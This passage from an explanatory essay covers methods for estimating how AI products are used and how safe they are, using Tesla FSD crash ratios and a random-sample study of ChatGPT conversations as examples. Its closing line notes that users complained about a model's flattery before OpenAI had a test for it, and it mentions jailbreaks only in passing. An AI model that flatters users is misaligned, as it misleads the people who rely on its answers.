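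The last row contains the value at which the conclusion reverses. An analyst could write, "Most users are satisfied, unless satisfied users were more than nine times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones." Readers can then judge whether a ninefold difference is believable without having to accept the analyst's estimate of the ratio.

Contacting a few of the silent users would be better still. If researchers pick 100 of them at random, persuade them all to answer and find that 70 are satisfied, the estimate for all users is 76%. That is the 27% who volunteered and were satisfied, plus 70% of the 70% who stayed silent. The uncertainty is about 6 percentage points either way, so the range shrinks from 70 points to about 12.

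The same reasoning applies to Tesla's crash figures. After adjustment for road type, FSD had 0.51 times as many major collisions as manual driving. Selection would explain this entire difference if people driving manually would have crashed 0.51 times as often on the miles where owners chose FSD as on the miles driven manually. A single hidden difference between the two sets of miles would have to be very large to produce that result. For example, if bad conditions made crashes four times as likely and accounted for 40% of manual miles, they would have to account for only about 4% of FSD miles.

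Several smaller differences could together produce a crash ratio of 0.51. If owners used FSD in better weather, in safer places and when they were more alert, and each of these lowered the crash rate by 20%, the rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, of what it would otherwise be. Nobody outside Tesla can say whether the differences are that large. Tesla could help answer this by adding weather records and the time of each drive to its crash and mileage data. If the ratio stayed near 0.51 after adjusting for weather and time, it would be less likely that hidden differences explain it.

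### Random samples of usage logs

A company that keeps logs can avoid most of these assumptions by sampling conversations or drives at random. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. In that sample, 4.2% of messages were about computer programming and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

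The second figure is a useful check on forum evidence. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of r/ChatGPT that found a substantial increase in posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Forum readers could have seen that trend almost as it happened, but not how much of ChatGPT's use it represented. The log study could estimate that share, although its 1.9% figure counts messages rather than users.

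The study required access that only OpenAI could give, and most of its authors worked there. Software removed personal details from the messages, and AI models sorted them by topic, so no researcher had to read them. To study users' jobs and education, the team used a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. The study left out users who said they were under 18 and those who had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. Some self-selection therefore remained, and people who guard their privacy may use ChatGPT differently.

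With so many conversations, chance would shift the 1.9% figure by only about 0.03 percentage points. Mistakes by the AI models that sorted the conversations could shift it much more, as they can when a model counts rare jailbreaks. Very rare failures are also hard to measure, because a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up only about 11 times in the sample.

A random sample of logs is the best of these methods for estimating how often something happens, provided that an outsider can check how the company drew it. Bounds come next because they require the weakest assumptions, and a small random follow-up can make them narrow enough to use. Capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents public lists have missed, but lists of AI incidents are seldom independent. Reporting systems come last because they can't produce a rate.

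Adjusted comparisons instead estimate whether people would be safer without the software. A random sample of FSD drives would show how often the software makes mistakes on the trips owners choose, but not how the same owners would have driven those trips themselves. Giving free trials to randomly chosen owners would measure the software's effect on safety better than any adjustment.

Reporting systems work best for discovering unexpected faults, because researchers who count faults in a sample of logs have to decide which ones to count. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for flattery until its users complained.
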